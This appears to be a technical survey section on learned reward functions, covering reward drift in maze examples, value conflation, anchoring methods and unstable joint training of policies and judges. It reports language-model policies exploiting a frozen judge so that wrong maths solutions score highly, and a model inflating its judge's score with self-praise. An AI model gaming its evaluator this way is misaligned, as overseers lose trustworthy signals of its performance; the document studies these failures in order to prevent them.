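Designers can get such a theorem by letting η change only a potential. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does this with language models. But Gupta and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged and can make its estimates noisier. With exact policy-gradient updates, the potential's parameters would therefore receive no meta-gradient. Any benefit must come from the approximations in a real learning algorithm, or from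 a planner that looks only a few steps ahead.

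## How the trained reward drifts from the true one, and what holds it in place

When training adjusts a built-in reward through the agent's choices, the reward usually drifts away from the true one, even if the two were identical at the start. In the two-armed bandit, this drift did no harm until the designers added a third arm. In a maze, it can send the agent to the wrong place.

Suppose the built-in reward has two features:

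$$R_\eta = \eta_1\cdot\text{goal} + \eta_2\cdot\text{green}$$

"Goal" is 1 on the goal cell, "green" is 1 on any green cell, and each is 0 elsewhere. The true reward is 1 at the goal whatever its colour, so the designers start η at (1, 0). In every training maze, the goal is the only green cell.

### Features that coincide in training

In those mazes the agent gets η₁ + η₂ at the goal and nothing elsewhere, so the policy's loss depends only on the sum, and its gradient is the same for both parameters. If training pushes the sum from 1 to 2, each parameter rises by 0.5, and η moves from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5). The agent still heads for the goal in every training maze.

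Now put the agent in a maze with a green decoy one step away and a goal that isn't green twelve steps away. The episode ends at either cell. With a discount of 0.9 for every step, the decoy is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the goal is worth 0.9¹² × 1.5 ≈ 0.42, so the agent takes the decoy. With the original reward, the decoy was worth 0 and the goal 0.28. (These figures discount the first step as well, unlike the earlier grid-world figures. That lowers both numbers by a tenth and doesn't affect the choice.)

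If training adds the same amount d to both parameters, the agent starts to prefer the decoy when d passes about 0.46. This threshold depends on the maze. When the goal is 30 steps away, d = 0.05 is enough to make the agent prefer the decoy.

With only two hand-written features, the designers could avoid this problem by leaving colour out of the formula, and they probably would. They can't do that with a neural reward, because training adjusts the weight on any hidden unit that happens to be active at the goal, and nobody knows everything those units respond to elsewhere.

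### Larger rewards make choices sharper

The coincidence of goal and green explains how a push gets divided, but not why training pushes the sum up in the first place. One reason is familiar from the bandit, where a larger reward for arm A made the agent pick it more often. The agents that Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) studied in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* pick action a with a probability μ(a) proportional to exp(κQ(a)). Q(a) is the planner's value for the action, and a larger κ makes the choice sharper. The gradient on the reward parameters is

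$$\nabla_\eta\,\mu(a) = \kappa\,\mu(a)\Big[\nabla_\eta Q(a) - \sum_b \mu(b)\,\nabla_\eta Q(b)\Big].$$

Raising a reward parameter makes an action more likely if that action collects more of the parameter's feature than the agent's average choice. Suppose the green goal in a training maze is two steps to the left and a dead end lies to the right. Going left has a value of 0.81(η₁ + η₂) and going right has a value of 0. With κ = 1, the agent goes left 69% of the time when η₁ + η₂ is 1 and 83% of the time when it is 2, so training raises the sum.

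A sharper softmax weakens this pressure. Sorg and colleagues set κ to 100, and at that setting the agent would almost always go left here. But the pressure returns over longer distances. Thirty steps from the goal, a step towards it leads to a value of about 0.042 and a step away leads to about 0.034, so even with κ = 100 the agent picks the correct direction only 69% of the time.

With gradient training and a softmax, fixing the reward vector's length to remove this pressure would backfire in the maze. Among all pairs with η₁² + η₂² = 1, the sum η₁ + η₂ is largest at (0.71, 0.71), so training could no longer lengthen the vector and would rotate it towards green instead. In earlier work, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, searched only among reward vectors of length 1, which loses nothing for the agents they used because rescaling doesn't change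 those agents' behaviour. In the maze, holding η₁ + η₂ at 1 would stop the push without rotating the vector, but the designers would have to know which features coincide. A simpler option is to let training adjust κ, which can make choices sharper without changing what the agent prefers. Unless η is frozen, though, training will still change it to sharpen choices.

### Errors elsewhere in the network

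A value iteration network learns an extra penalty for walls because its planner expects to walk through them. The 2010 experiments of Sorg and colleagues measured how much this kind of compensation can be worth. A simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors, and the true reward is 1 for each worm. The designers can also reward the bird for actions that it hasn't taken recently in its current state. If the bird sees where the worm is and plans at least eight steps ahead, the true reward is already the best one. But if it can't see the worm until it is standing on it, the results look like this:

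| Bird | Weight on food | Weight on novelty | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 167 |
| Plans with the true reward | 1 | 0 | 116,000 |
| Plans with the best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 13 |
| Remembers where it has looked | – | – | 9 |

The bird did far worse with the true reward than it would have by moving at random. The best reward gave most of its weight to novelty, which has no value to the designers, because rewarding novelty made up for the bird's lack of memory.

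In another of their environments, a dark room has two cells that the bird cannot tell apart. A bird with the true reward kept going in and out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best reward included a heavy penalty (−0.963, against +0.267 for food) for being in places where the model had recently predicted badly. With this reward, the bird took the long way round and ate about six times as many worms.

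This kind of compensation can carry over to other environments. Sorg and colleagues rounded the weights to 0.25 for food, −1 for model error and 0.05 for novelty, and the resulting reward worked almost perfectly both in the environment with the dark room and in another where a fan blew the bird off course. These features describe the bird's own weaknesses, which it still had in the new environment. A penalty on particular walls or on a colour would be less likely to transfer so well.

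Sorg and colleagues also varied how far ahead the bird could plan. Changing the reward helped most at intermediate depths. It made no difference at depth zero, where the bird acted randomly, or at depth eight or more, where planning was complete. They conjecture that an unlimited agent never gains by pursuing a reward other than the designer's. If so, improving the planner should remove this cause of drift. But they found their rewards by search, so the results show which ones work best, not whether gradient descent would reach them.

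### Reward and model can be wrong together

The maze agent can also arrive at (1.5, 0.5) by compensating for an error in its model. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that half of all attempts to enter a final cell end the episode with no reward. If training makes the predicted returns match the observed ones, it will raise η₁ + η₂ to 2, because a half chance of 2 is worth the same as a certain 1. Every predicted return in training is then correct, even though both the reward and the model are wrong.

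Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, study such combinations in general. They define a model as a reward function together with a prediction of what each action does. A model is *proper value equivalent* for a set of policies if it gives the correct value function for every policy in the set. Many different models usually meet this condition, even when the set contains every possible policy. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model meets it for all deterministic policies, any policy that is optimal for the model is also optimal in the real environment. An inaccurate reward in such a model therefore does no harm to an agent that stays where it was trained, as long as the agent keeps the inaccurate predictions that go with it.

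This is less helpful to anyone who wants to read η or repair one part of the agent at a time. If the designers later correct the maze model, the reward at a green goal will be twice what it should be. Grimm and colleagues also point out that the guarantee can fail if the set leaves out a single deterministic policy, since that policy might be the only optimal one. Even the full guarantee covers only one environment, so it doesn't extend from mazes without decoys to mazes with them.

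Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in value equivalence. Reducing an upper bound does not always lead to the right model. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that losses of this family, as normally used, can fail to recover the correct model and value function, and proposes corrections.

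He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured the errors directly. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. From states the agents had visited, they tried every possible sequence of up to eight actions in Cart Pole and up to four in the others. For each sequence, they added up the discounted rewards the model predicted and compared the total with the rewards from the real environment. In all three environments, the error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. This pattern seemed to become more pronounced with training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less varied. Early models were also inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander.

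The learned model's errors hurt planning. He and colleagues replaced the policy network's suggestions with uniform ones, so that the search could explore freely, and replaced the learned values with random continuations inside the model. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with a perfect model. In normal use, the policy network keeps MuZero's search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

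An error in the summed rewards can come from the reward predictor or from the predicted states, and this experiment doesn't separate the two. Replacing the reward predictor with an exact formula would still leave any error from the predicted states. The policy network also protects only in situations like those in training. In the decoy maze, a policy network trained on green goals would probably suggest the decoy.

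### Long-term value inside the immediate reward

A trained reward can also start rewarding things that merely lead to the true reward. In the last of their 2010 experiments, Sorg and colleagues used Acrobot, a two-jointed arm that has to swing its tip up to a height of 0.5. The true reward was −1 for every step until it got there. The best reward they found was about −0.1 plus the current height. This helped a simple learner, but an agent that could hold the tip at 0.4 would receive 0.3 a step for as long as it didn't finish.

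Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse how little of this it takes to ruin an agent's behaviour. They say that a reward r̂ *conflates* reward and value to degree β if, apart from its scale and an added constant,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*.$$

The optimal value function, V_*, measures how good a state is in the long run compared with the average. In the example, an agent moves round a loop of three states.

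1. In the common state the reward is 0. An attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε.
2. In the instrumental state, which is only a means to an end, the reward is −1. The agent can stay or move on.
3. In the terminal goal the reward is a large number M. The agent then goes back to the common state.

The best policy always moves on. The worst possible policy moves to the instrumental state and stays there, for an average reward of −1.

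With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, always moving on earns about 1.12 per step. Relative to the common state, the three states have values of 0, 16.8 and 18.9. The instrumental state is almost as valuable as the goal because the agent has already done the hard part, which is leaving the common state. If the trained reward becomes a mix of 13% value and 87% true reward, the instrumental state's reward rises from −1 to 1.31. Staying there then earns 1.31 per step and always moving on earns 1.24, so the agent stays, and its true average reward is −1. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, a mix with just over 0.2% value is enough to make the agent stay.

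Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that if the degree of conflation stays above some fixed minimum, however small, the agent ends up with the worst possible average reward when M is large enough and ε is small enough. They attribute this to the environment, where high-reward states are hard to revisit and the agent can stay as long as it likes in some states with low reward but high value. The theorem covers only this example, and they expect their exact definition to be too strict for real rewards, but they describe a case that looks similar. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a reward learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

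The maze has both properties, since the episode ends at the goal and the agent can stand next to it indefinitely. Suppose training adds a reward x for each step the agent spends on the cell beside the goal. Waiting there forever is worth 9x and finishing is worth 0.9, so the agent never finishes if x is more than 0.1, which is a ninth of the cell's true value. With a discount of 0.99, the threshold falls to about a hundredth of the true value.

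When a reward is learned from human feedback, value enters it through people's choices. Someone who compares two short clips will prefer the one where the agent gets closer to the treasure, even if neither clip reaches it. The usual method treats this preference as evidence about immediate reward. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, suggests scoring each clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state, and learning the two functions separately. Designers who have the reward as code don't need human comparisons, but training through a short-sighted planner can cause the same problem.

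The 2011 experiments of Sorg and colleagues are among the closest to Hubinger's trainable version. The reward started as an exact copy of the true one, a planner used it to choose actions, and policy gradients based on the true reward changed it from the first step. The task was a 5×5 maze with eight pits, and the agent went back to the start after each success. With a separate trainable number for every combination of state, action and next state, performance became nearly optimal, even for a planner that looked only one step ahead. The goal is more than one step from the start, so the trained reward must have ranked actions by their long-term consequences, which means it had absorbed at least some value. Sorg and colleagues measured performance in the maze where each reward was learned, with the planner it was learned for. A deeper planner given the same reward might have loitered instead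 of going to the goal.

### Pulling the parameters back

To compare anchors on the decoy maze, we assume the policy's loss pushes each parameter up by a constant 0.1, though a real push would shrink as the policy improved. Every regression below has a weight of 1.

| Anchor | Where η settles | Value of decoy | Value of non-green goal | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 0.2 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.42 | Decoy |
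| Penalty, λ = 0.25 | (1.4, 0.4) | 0.36 | 0.40 | Goal |
| Regression on training rewards | (1.05, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.30 | Goal |
| The same with slight weight decay | (0.55, 0.55) | 0.50 | 0.16 | Decoy |
| Regression that includes decoys | (1.1, 0) | 0 | 0.31 | Goal |
| Shaping only | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.28 | Goal |

The simplest anchor is a penalty on distance from the starting parameters η₀:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\eta-\eta_0\rVert^2$$

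The penalty pulls each parameter back with a force of λ times the distance d it has moved, so η settles where this pull balances the push of 0.1, at λd = 0.1. To keep d below 0.46, λ must be more than about 0.22. Calculating this minimum requires knowing both the push and the mazes the agent will face. If the push doubles, λ has to double. For a goal 30 steps away, λ has to be about 2. A large enough λ is always safe, but it also blocks harmless rescaling and the adjustments η was unfrozen to allow.

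Regression on the rewards observed in training compares the built-in reward with the true one, but the training data contain only green goals, so it can only make η₁ + η₂ equal 1. The pairs (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all fit perfectly. In the table, the parameters stay close to (1, 0) under regression alone only because they started there and every gradient so far has been the same for both, which preserves the difference between them.

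Weight decay, a routine part of training neural networks, ends that luck by shrinking every weight slightly towards zero. Among the pairs that fit the data perfectly, it pulls the weights towards the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is (0.5, 0.5), or about (0.55, 0.55) with the push. At (0.5, 0.5) the decoy is worth 0.45 and the non-green goal only 0.14. If each training step shrinks the weights by 0.01%, the agent starts to prefer the decoy after about 6,500 steps, while the regression loss stays near zero. Designers should at least exempt η from weight decay, or make it decay towards (1, 0), which amounts to the penalty above.

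### Labelling states that training never visits

Designers who have the reward as code can add to the regression's data by recolouring cells at random and running the code on the resulting states. A green cell that is not the goal gets a label of 0, which supplies the missing equation, η₂ = 0. With equal weight on goals and decoys, η settles at (1.1, 0), so the whole push goes into the goal's parameter, where it only changes the scale of the reward. This is the only anchor in the table that allows the useful kind of change and blocks the harmful kind.

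Varying the features independently of one another works even if nobody foresees this particular decoy. If the reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, 20 well-chosen states are enough to fix every weight. The method gets weaker as the reward gets more flexible, because a neural reward can still be wrong about kinds of state that the recolouring never produces.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* takes a related approach with human comparisons, penalizing the total correction along a whole run. Where the original reward already ranks two runs correctly, the penalty discourages correcting either one. Where the ranking is wrong, it discourages correcting the preferred run, so training tends to lower the reward of the other run, even though raising the preferred run's reward would fit the comparisons equally well. In the maze, comparing a run that ends at a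 decoy with one that ends at the goal would hold down the reward for green. But the method gets its runs from the current agent and a reference policy, so in mazes without decoys it would never find a run that ends at one. It also relaxes its penalties over time in case the original reward is wrong, which designers who start from the true reward have no reason to do.

### Freezing first

Freezing the reward for the first training steps, as Hubinger suggested, gives the rest of the network time to learn, and a better network produces a smaller gradient on the reward parameters. In the training maze with the goal two steps to the left, if κ grows during the frozen phase until the agent goes left 99% of the time, the gradient on each reward parameter after unfreezing is about 0.05, compared with 0.17 when κ is 1. The gradient also shrinks faster as the rewards grow. If κ is held fixed after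 unfreezing, η takes about 50 times as many small steps to reach the point where the agent prefers the decoy.

Freezing the trained reward for a time slows its drift from the true one but doesn't change the drift's direction, because features that coincided before the unfreezing still coincide afterwards. The trained reward still reaches the same end point, only later. Limits on how much each update may change the policy have the same effect.

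There is some evidence that the frozen phase itself works well. Sharma (2024), in *Enhanced Robot Planning and Perception Through Environment Prediction*, reports an experiment from the paper *D2CoPlan* (2022), in which a team of simulated flying robots tries to keep as many moving targets in view as possible. One network predicts where the targets will be, and a second, the planner, chooses the robots' moves. The experiment compared three ways of training them:

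- both together from scratch
- each separately, then combined
- the planner first, then the predictor, using the error in the frozen planner's choices

The agent covered the most targets when the predictor was trained with the planner frozen. Sharma suggests that the frozen planner let the predictor learn patterns that helped in choosing moves, not just in drawing accurate maps, and that joint training might have needed more time to learn the same thing. The predictor had only 100 training examples, so the ranking could change with more data.

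The comparison is loose, because the frozen part was a learned planner rather than a reward and the networks learned by imitating an expert algorithm. Still, the experiment suggests that a network can adapt well to a fixed component in its middle, which supports Wichers's permanently frozen reward at least as much as Hubinger's schedule. The planner stayed frozen, so the experiment gives no evidence about the effects of unfreezing.

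### Allowing only shaping

The designers can also keep the true reward fixed and let training change only a potential Φ, which by the shaping theorem does not change the optimal policy. In the maze, this rules out the decoy error. Green appears only on cells that end the episode, where Φ must be zero, so training cannot reward green. If an implementation let Φ reach 0.56 on green cells, entering the decoy would add 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.5 to the reward, and the agent would make the original mistake again.

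Shaping also deals with absorbed value. An agent that waits next to the goal keeps collecting an ordinary bonus, but with a potential Φ on that cell it loses 0.1Φ for every step it waits. Marklund and colleagues mention a related 2024 result by Knox and colleagues that using the optimal advantage function as the reward preserves the optimal policies, whereas using the value function can be disastrous. The optimal advantage function scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one. Knox and colleagues also found that agents did poorly with rewards that only approximated this function. A built-in reward that keeps the exact shaping formula avoids that problem because the formula preserves the optimal policies for any Φ.

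Shaping cannot correct a planner's mistakes along the way. Sorg and colleagues show this with two routes that have the same start and end but different middle squares. The potentials in the middle cancel, so shaping changes the total reward of both routes by the same amount. An unrestricted reward can make one middle square less attractive than the other, which helps if the planner misjudges that square.

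In the maze experiments, unrestricted rewards clearly beat shaping for two planners that relied on random samples. One estimated each action from two sampled outcomes, and the other from 100 sampled runs. With sampling, a few unlucky falls into a pit can spoil the estimate for a good route, and shaping cannot correct errors that arise in the middle of a plan. Shaping helped even less when the planners looked further ahead. But the best shaping potential does as well as the best unrestricted reward for a planner that considers every outcome exactly and is limited only in how far ahead it looks.

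Shaping therefore has no drawback when the planner's only fault is a short horizon. When the planner has other faults, designers must choose between a better score in training and a reward they can still trust, and improving the planner might be a better use of their effort. Shaping also can't scale up the whole reward, so the agent needs a separate κ to make sharper choices.

### Matching the total return

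Zhang and colleagues anchor their built-in reward with a looser kind of regression. For each segment of a run, they penalise the squared gap between the two totals:

$$\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \sum_t R_\eta(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2$$

The learned reward function can shift reward to earlier steps, where it may be easier to learn from, as long as the total stays the same. Zhang and colleagues use this constraint to keep the learned and true rewards on roughly the same scale and to make training more stable.

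Return matching is a fairly weak constraint on the learned reward. On two simulated walking robots, the learned return was generally higher than the true return in the first half of training and lower later. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the higher early returns may have kept the policy from settling too soon. In the maze, return matching determines only the sum η₁ + η₂, as ordinary regression does, because every training run ends at a green goal.

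Matching only the total reward of each run also allows a mistake that ordinary regression would catch. Suppose the built-in reward gives 0.5 on the cell beside the goal and 0.5 at the goal. The rewards on every direct run add up to 1, so the loss is zero. But waiting beside the goal forever is worth 4.5, while finishing is worth 0.45. If the agent can wait in training, it will probably try it, and the loss will then correct the reward. If the training mazes have one-way corridors that keep the agent moving, the mistake will go unnoticed until the agent reaches a maze where it can stand still.

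## Why training the reward and the policy together can become unstable

The decoy-maze calculations treated the push on the reward parameters as constant. In a real training run, that push depends on the policy's current behavior, and the policy depends on the current reward, so each keeps changing the other's learning problem. Training can then oscillate or diverge, even if either part would learn without trouble with the other held fixed.

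### Two feedback loops

A system with only two parameters can have both problems. Let θ be the strength of a policy's tendency towards some habit, such as writing long answers, and let η be the weight the reward function gives that habit. Either can be negative. The habit contributes θη to the policy's reward. The derivative of this product is η with respect to θ, and θ with respect to η.

Suppose the policy maximises the product while the reward's training minimises it, so that the reward falls for whatever the policy does. With a step size of 0.1, and both updates computed from the old values, the rule is

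$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + 0.1\,\eta, \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta - 0.1\,\theta.$$

While the policy favours the habit, the reward for the habit falls, eventually below zero. The policy then turns against the habit, and the reward rises again. One cycle takes about 63 steps. The only point where both values stop changing is (0, 0), but each update multiplies θ² + η² by 1.01, so the pair spirals away from it. After 500 steps, the pair is about twelve times as far from (0, 0) as when it started. Using the new θ to update η stops this growth, but the cycling continues indefinitely.

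In adversarial reward learning, a judge learns to tell an agent's behaviour from an expert's, while the agent earns reward by passing for the expert.

Now suppose that both sides maximise the product:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + 0.1\,\eta, \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta + 0.1\,\theta.$$

From (1, 1), both numbers grow by 10% a step and reach about 117 after 50 steps. Small differences at the start determine the outcome, whether or not the habit is a good one. From (1, −0.9) both numbers end up positive, and from (0.9, −1) both end up negative. An agent that rewards itself is in roughly this situation, because its policy moves towards what the reward favours and its reward moves towards what the policy already does.

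Hubinger's trainable version resembles the loop in which both sides maximise, but training on the true reward slows the growth. In the two-armed bandit, let θ be the sharpness of the planner's choices and η the difference between the arms' built-in rewards. The agent picks the better arm with probability σ(θη), which is also its true return, and training raises θ and η to increase it. Starting from 1, each reaches only about 1.7 in 50 steps, because the gradient shrinks as the return approaches its maximum of 1. If the designers trained θ and η to increase the built-in reward instead, nothing would slow their growth.

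### Noisy rewards from an untrained judge

Even without cycling or runaway growth, two learners can slow each other's learning early in training. Suppose a robot looks around a room to identify which of ten objects it contains. A judge guesses the object from what the robot has seen, and the robot's reward is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the right object. An untrained robot looks in useless places, so the judge has little to learn from. The untrained judge's guesses are mostly noise, so the robot can't learn where to look.

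The logarithm makes this worse. If the untrained judge's probability for the right object wanders between 0.01 and 0.2, the reward varies by about 3. Once the judge is good and the probability stays between 0.8 and 0.99, the reward varies by only about 0.2. The noise is therefore largest when the judge deserves the least trust. A *clipped linear* reward avoids this. It takes the probability itself, subtracts the 0.1 that pure guessing would give, and replaces negative results with zero. The reward then varies by 0.1 with the untrained judge and by 0.19 with the good one.

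A built-in reward function that starts as an exact copy of the true one can still produce wrong rewards early in training, because its inputs may be inaccurate. If a decoder still has to learn where the agent and the goal are, the function's output is noise until it does. It seems sensible to train the decoder before the reward influences anything else.

### When the policy exploits a fixed judge

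Freezing the reward breaks both feedback loops, but the policy can easily exploit any mistakes in a frozen reward. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives a severe example. Small language models were trained to solve maths problems, with a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge. The judge read the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and gave the solution a score between 0 and 1. In a test of judges, it assessed 89.42% of solutions correctly. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each of 10,000 problems, trained on the judge's scores, and went through the problems ten times.

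With the judge frozen, the policy's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120. Over the same period its training reward jumped to nearly 1.0, so it had found wrong solutions that the judge scored highly. The size of the collapse is uncertain because the paper's results table gives this policy a much lower score, 29.7%. A second language model also collapsed, and its average over five maths benchmarks fell from 38.5% to 24.8%.

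Hong and colleagues then let the judge keep learning by training it after each batch to score a correct solution above an incorrect one. The correct solutions came from the policy, and a simple program confirmed them by comparing the final answer with the reference. For the incorrect ones, a language model rewrote a correct solution to reach a wrong answer, and the program checked that the answer was wrong. In a preliminary test, 96% of the solutions the program accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones because it often failed to read answers in unusual formats.

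With the updated judge, training rewards stayed around 0.5 and accuracy on MATH-500 reached 58.05%. The judge's test accuracy stayed at about 89.7% throughout, so updating it evidently did not make it a better judge in general. The updates may have corrected the judge on the kinds of solution that the current policy was writing, but it isn't obvious how, because the incorrect examples were rewritten solutions rather than the policy's actual exploits.

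This loop does not become unstable, presumably because the judge is trained to fit labels that stay the same however the policy changes, rather than simply to lower the score of whatever the policy does.

Another comparison in the same experiment matters more for designers who have the true reward as code. A policy trained directly on the checking program's verdicts, with no judge, reached 57.55% on MATH-500 and came within about half a point of the policy trained with the updated judge on the five-benchmark average. Most of the benefit of updating the judge came from repairing damage the judge had caused.

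A reward function that uses a smoothed threshold or a fitted network has errors the agent can exploit, but an exact frozen copy of the true reward, as in Wichers's version, does not. Agents that plan with their reward may be even more vulnerable to these errors, because a planner searches for high-scoring plans before each action, while a policy comes to exploit the errors only through training.

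Designers can also use code to score the part of the reward that it can check. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models that learn to predict how an environment will respond to an agent, and warns that such a model can raise its judge's score by adding praise for its own prediction. Part of the reward therefore comes from a rule-based check of right or wrong, which praise does not affect.

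### One network that both acts and judges

In Cooper, the policy and the judge have separate weights. *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a rule scores each answer 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. These scores train the policy. The same answers and scores then train the model to say whether an answer is correct, choose the better of two answers, and repair a wrong one.

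This worked well on problems that combine images and text. The original model averaged 49.1% on seven maths benchmarks. Training it only to solve problems raised the average to 55.2%, and the full method raised it to 58.8%. The model's average on tests of judging also rose, from 42.0% to 54.1%.

In Liu and colleagues' training equations, the policy's reward comes from a rule, not from the model's own judgement. They describe a feedback loop in which better judging produces better policy gradients, but better judging can help the policy only through the weights the two share, or when the model checks and revises its answers after training. If the model becomes too generous a judge, its training rewards stay the same, so no runaway loop develops.

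Sharing weights can also do harm. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, adapted the method to a three-billion-parameter model that writes Python. They froze the original weights and trained only an *adapter*, a set of added weights that made up about 1% of the total. The policy's reward was the share of unit tests its program passed, minus a penalty for errors such as crashes. After each policy update, they also trained the same adapter to choose the better of two programs and to repair a failed one. They trained a baseline agent on the test results alone.

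To measure how far each model had moved from the original, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities to every output. They also tested both models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that neither had trained on. These are the results at the fifth of six planned rounds:

| Measure | Test results only | With judging and repair |
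|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| HumanEval, first attempt | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| Pass rate on training problems | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| Tokens per training solution | about 180 | 95 |

The original model also scored 79.6% on HumanEval. The model trained on the extra tasks moved about 34 times as far from the original as the baseline did, despite a stronger penalty on KL divergence. One round later, its pass rate on the training problems reached its highest value, 69.6%, but its HumanEval score was still only 77.4%. Training on repairs didn't improve the model's ability to make them. The original model fixed 4 of 34 failed programs, and the final one fixed 3 of 36.

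The HumanEval gap is about four problems in a single run, so it could be chance. The difference in KL divergence is much larger, but Batjargal and Tomuro trained the model with the extra tasks for more steps than the baseline, so some of that difference may come from longer training.

In this experiment too, the policy's reward came from running the programs, so the results show training tasks interfering through shared weights rather than a reward drifting. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest why the interference was worse than in SPARK. In maths, solving, judging and repairing all produce reasoning followed by an answer. In code, solving produces a whole program, while choosing between two programs produces a single token. Training on the short outputs may have made the programs shorter. The repair exercises may also have contributed, because their targets were often standard solutions rather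 than corrections of the model's own mistakes.

One paper recommends giving the judge its own adapter on top of the same frozen model, but does not test this. Hubinger's design is similar in that the reward's parameters, η, are separate from the policy's weights. But if the reward takes its inputs from layers that the policy also uses, an update to the policy can change those inputs even when η stays the same. Designers can prevent this by freezing those layers or giving the reward a separate copy of them.

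### Agents graded by their own answers

The runaway loop appears when the policy's reward depends on the policy's own output. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian et al., 2026) tested three methods of this kind on maths problems without answer keys. In TTRL, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and each solution whose answer matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. The other two, RENT and Intuitor, reward the model for being confident in the words it produces.

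Yang and colleagues prove that majority voting reinforces whichever answer is already more likely. Their argument is easiest to follow with three solutions per problem and only two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Let p be the probability that a solution is right. If all three agree, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing. If two are right, training pushes the log-odds of the right answer up by √2/3, and if two are wrong, it pushes them down by the same amount. The average push, for a step size of 1, is

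$$\frac{\sqrt2}{3}\left[3p^2(1-p) - 3p(1-p)^2\right] = \sqrt2\,p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The push is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. At p = 0.4, it is −0.07, so training makes the wrong answer more likely. With an answer key, every mixed group would push the model towards the right answer, and the average push would be √2 p(1 − p), or +0.34 at p = 0.4.

The theory leaves out some features of real training, such as a limit on the size of each update. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) states that this limit favours behaviour the model is already likely to produce, and that the paper's theory of collapse does not cover models that grade their answers in words, as Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding models do.

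In the experiments, all three methods became unstable on a seven-billion-parameter model. With the two confidence-based rewards, the differences in reward between solutions shrank while the solutions became excessively long. TTRL worked for a while and then collapsed. On two smaller models, TTRL didn't collapse, but it was mostly less accurate than the method Yang and colleagues propose.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why adding training problems can make this instability worse. When problems share parameters, reinforcing an answer to one problem also makes it slightly more likely on the others. With enough problems, these effects add up, and the model often ends up giving the same answer to everything while its self-assessed reward goes to 1. In Ding's mathematical model, the number of problems at which this collapse sets in is roughly proportional to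 1/λ², where λ is the strength of the coupling between problems, so halving the coupling would allow about four times as many problems. When Ding removed the shared direction of change from the training of a small Transformer, the collapse disappeared, and it returned when Ding restored that direction.

A built-in reward is designed to use the same η in every maze. If an agent trained η on its own judgments, an error that started in one maze would immediately apply in all the others.

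### Taking the reward from another model

To remedy this, Yang and colleagues train two models together, without shared weights, and reward each for agreeing with the other's majority answer. They prove that two idealised models that learn at the same rate will both converge on the right answer if their initial probabilities of giving it add up to more than 1. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the stronger model corrects the weaker one. If they are 0.6 and 0.3, both end up wrong, although the stronger model would have learned the right answer by itself.

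The method depends on the models making different mistakes. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the same wrong answer to 1.8% of problems, compared with 5.2% for two sets of answers from the same Qwen model. Across 12 training runs, pairs that disagreed more gained more over TTRL.

At the end of training, the Qwen and Llama models each scored about 22 percentage points higher on MATH-500 than they did with TTRL. Much of that gap comes from TTRL's late collapse. In the paper's main comparison, the Qwen model scored 74.4% with TTRL and 76.4% with the full version of the new method, so stopping TTRL before it collapsed would apparently have removed most of the gap. Using two models does not fully explain the advantage. When Yang and colleagues trained the same two models separately with TTRL and pooled their votes, the pair scored 2.0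 to 3.1 points lower on average than the pair trained together.

### Why the results differ

The source of the policy's reward seems to matter more than whether the policy and the judge share weights.

| System | What rewards the policy | Weights of policy and judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, frozen judge | The judge | Separate | Policy exploited the judge |
| Hong and colleagues, updated judge | The judge, which trains on checked answers | Separate | Stable |
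| Liu and colleagues | Answer key | Shared | Better solving and judging |
| Batjargal and Tomuro | Unit tests | Shared | Large change in the policy, no lasting gain |
| TTRL | The model's own majority answer | Shared | Late collapse on some models |
| Yang and colleagues | Another model's majority answer | Separate | Stable |

None of the systems with outside labels showed runaway instability. Sharing weights caused a milder problem, and only when the tasks produced very different outputs. The comparison is rough, because the systems also differ in their models, tasks and length of training. All of them use the judge to train a policy, not to plan, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a planner uses the reward.

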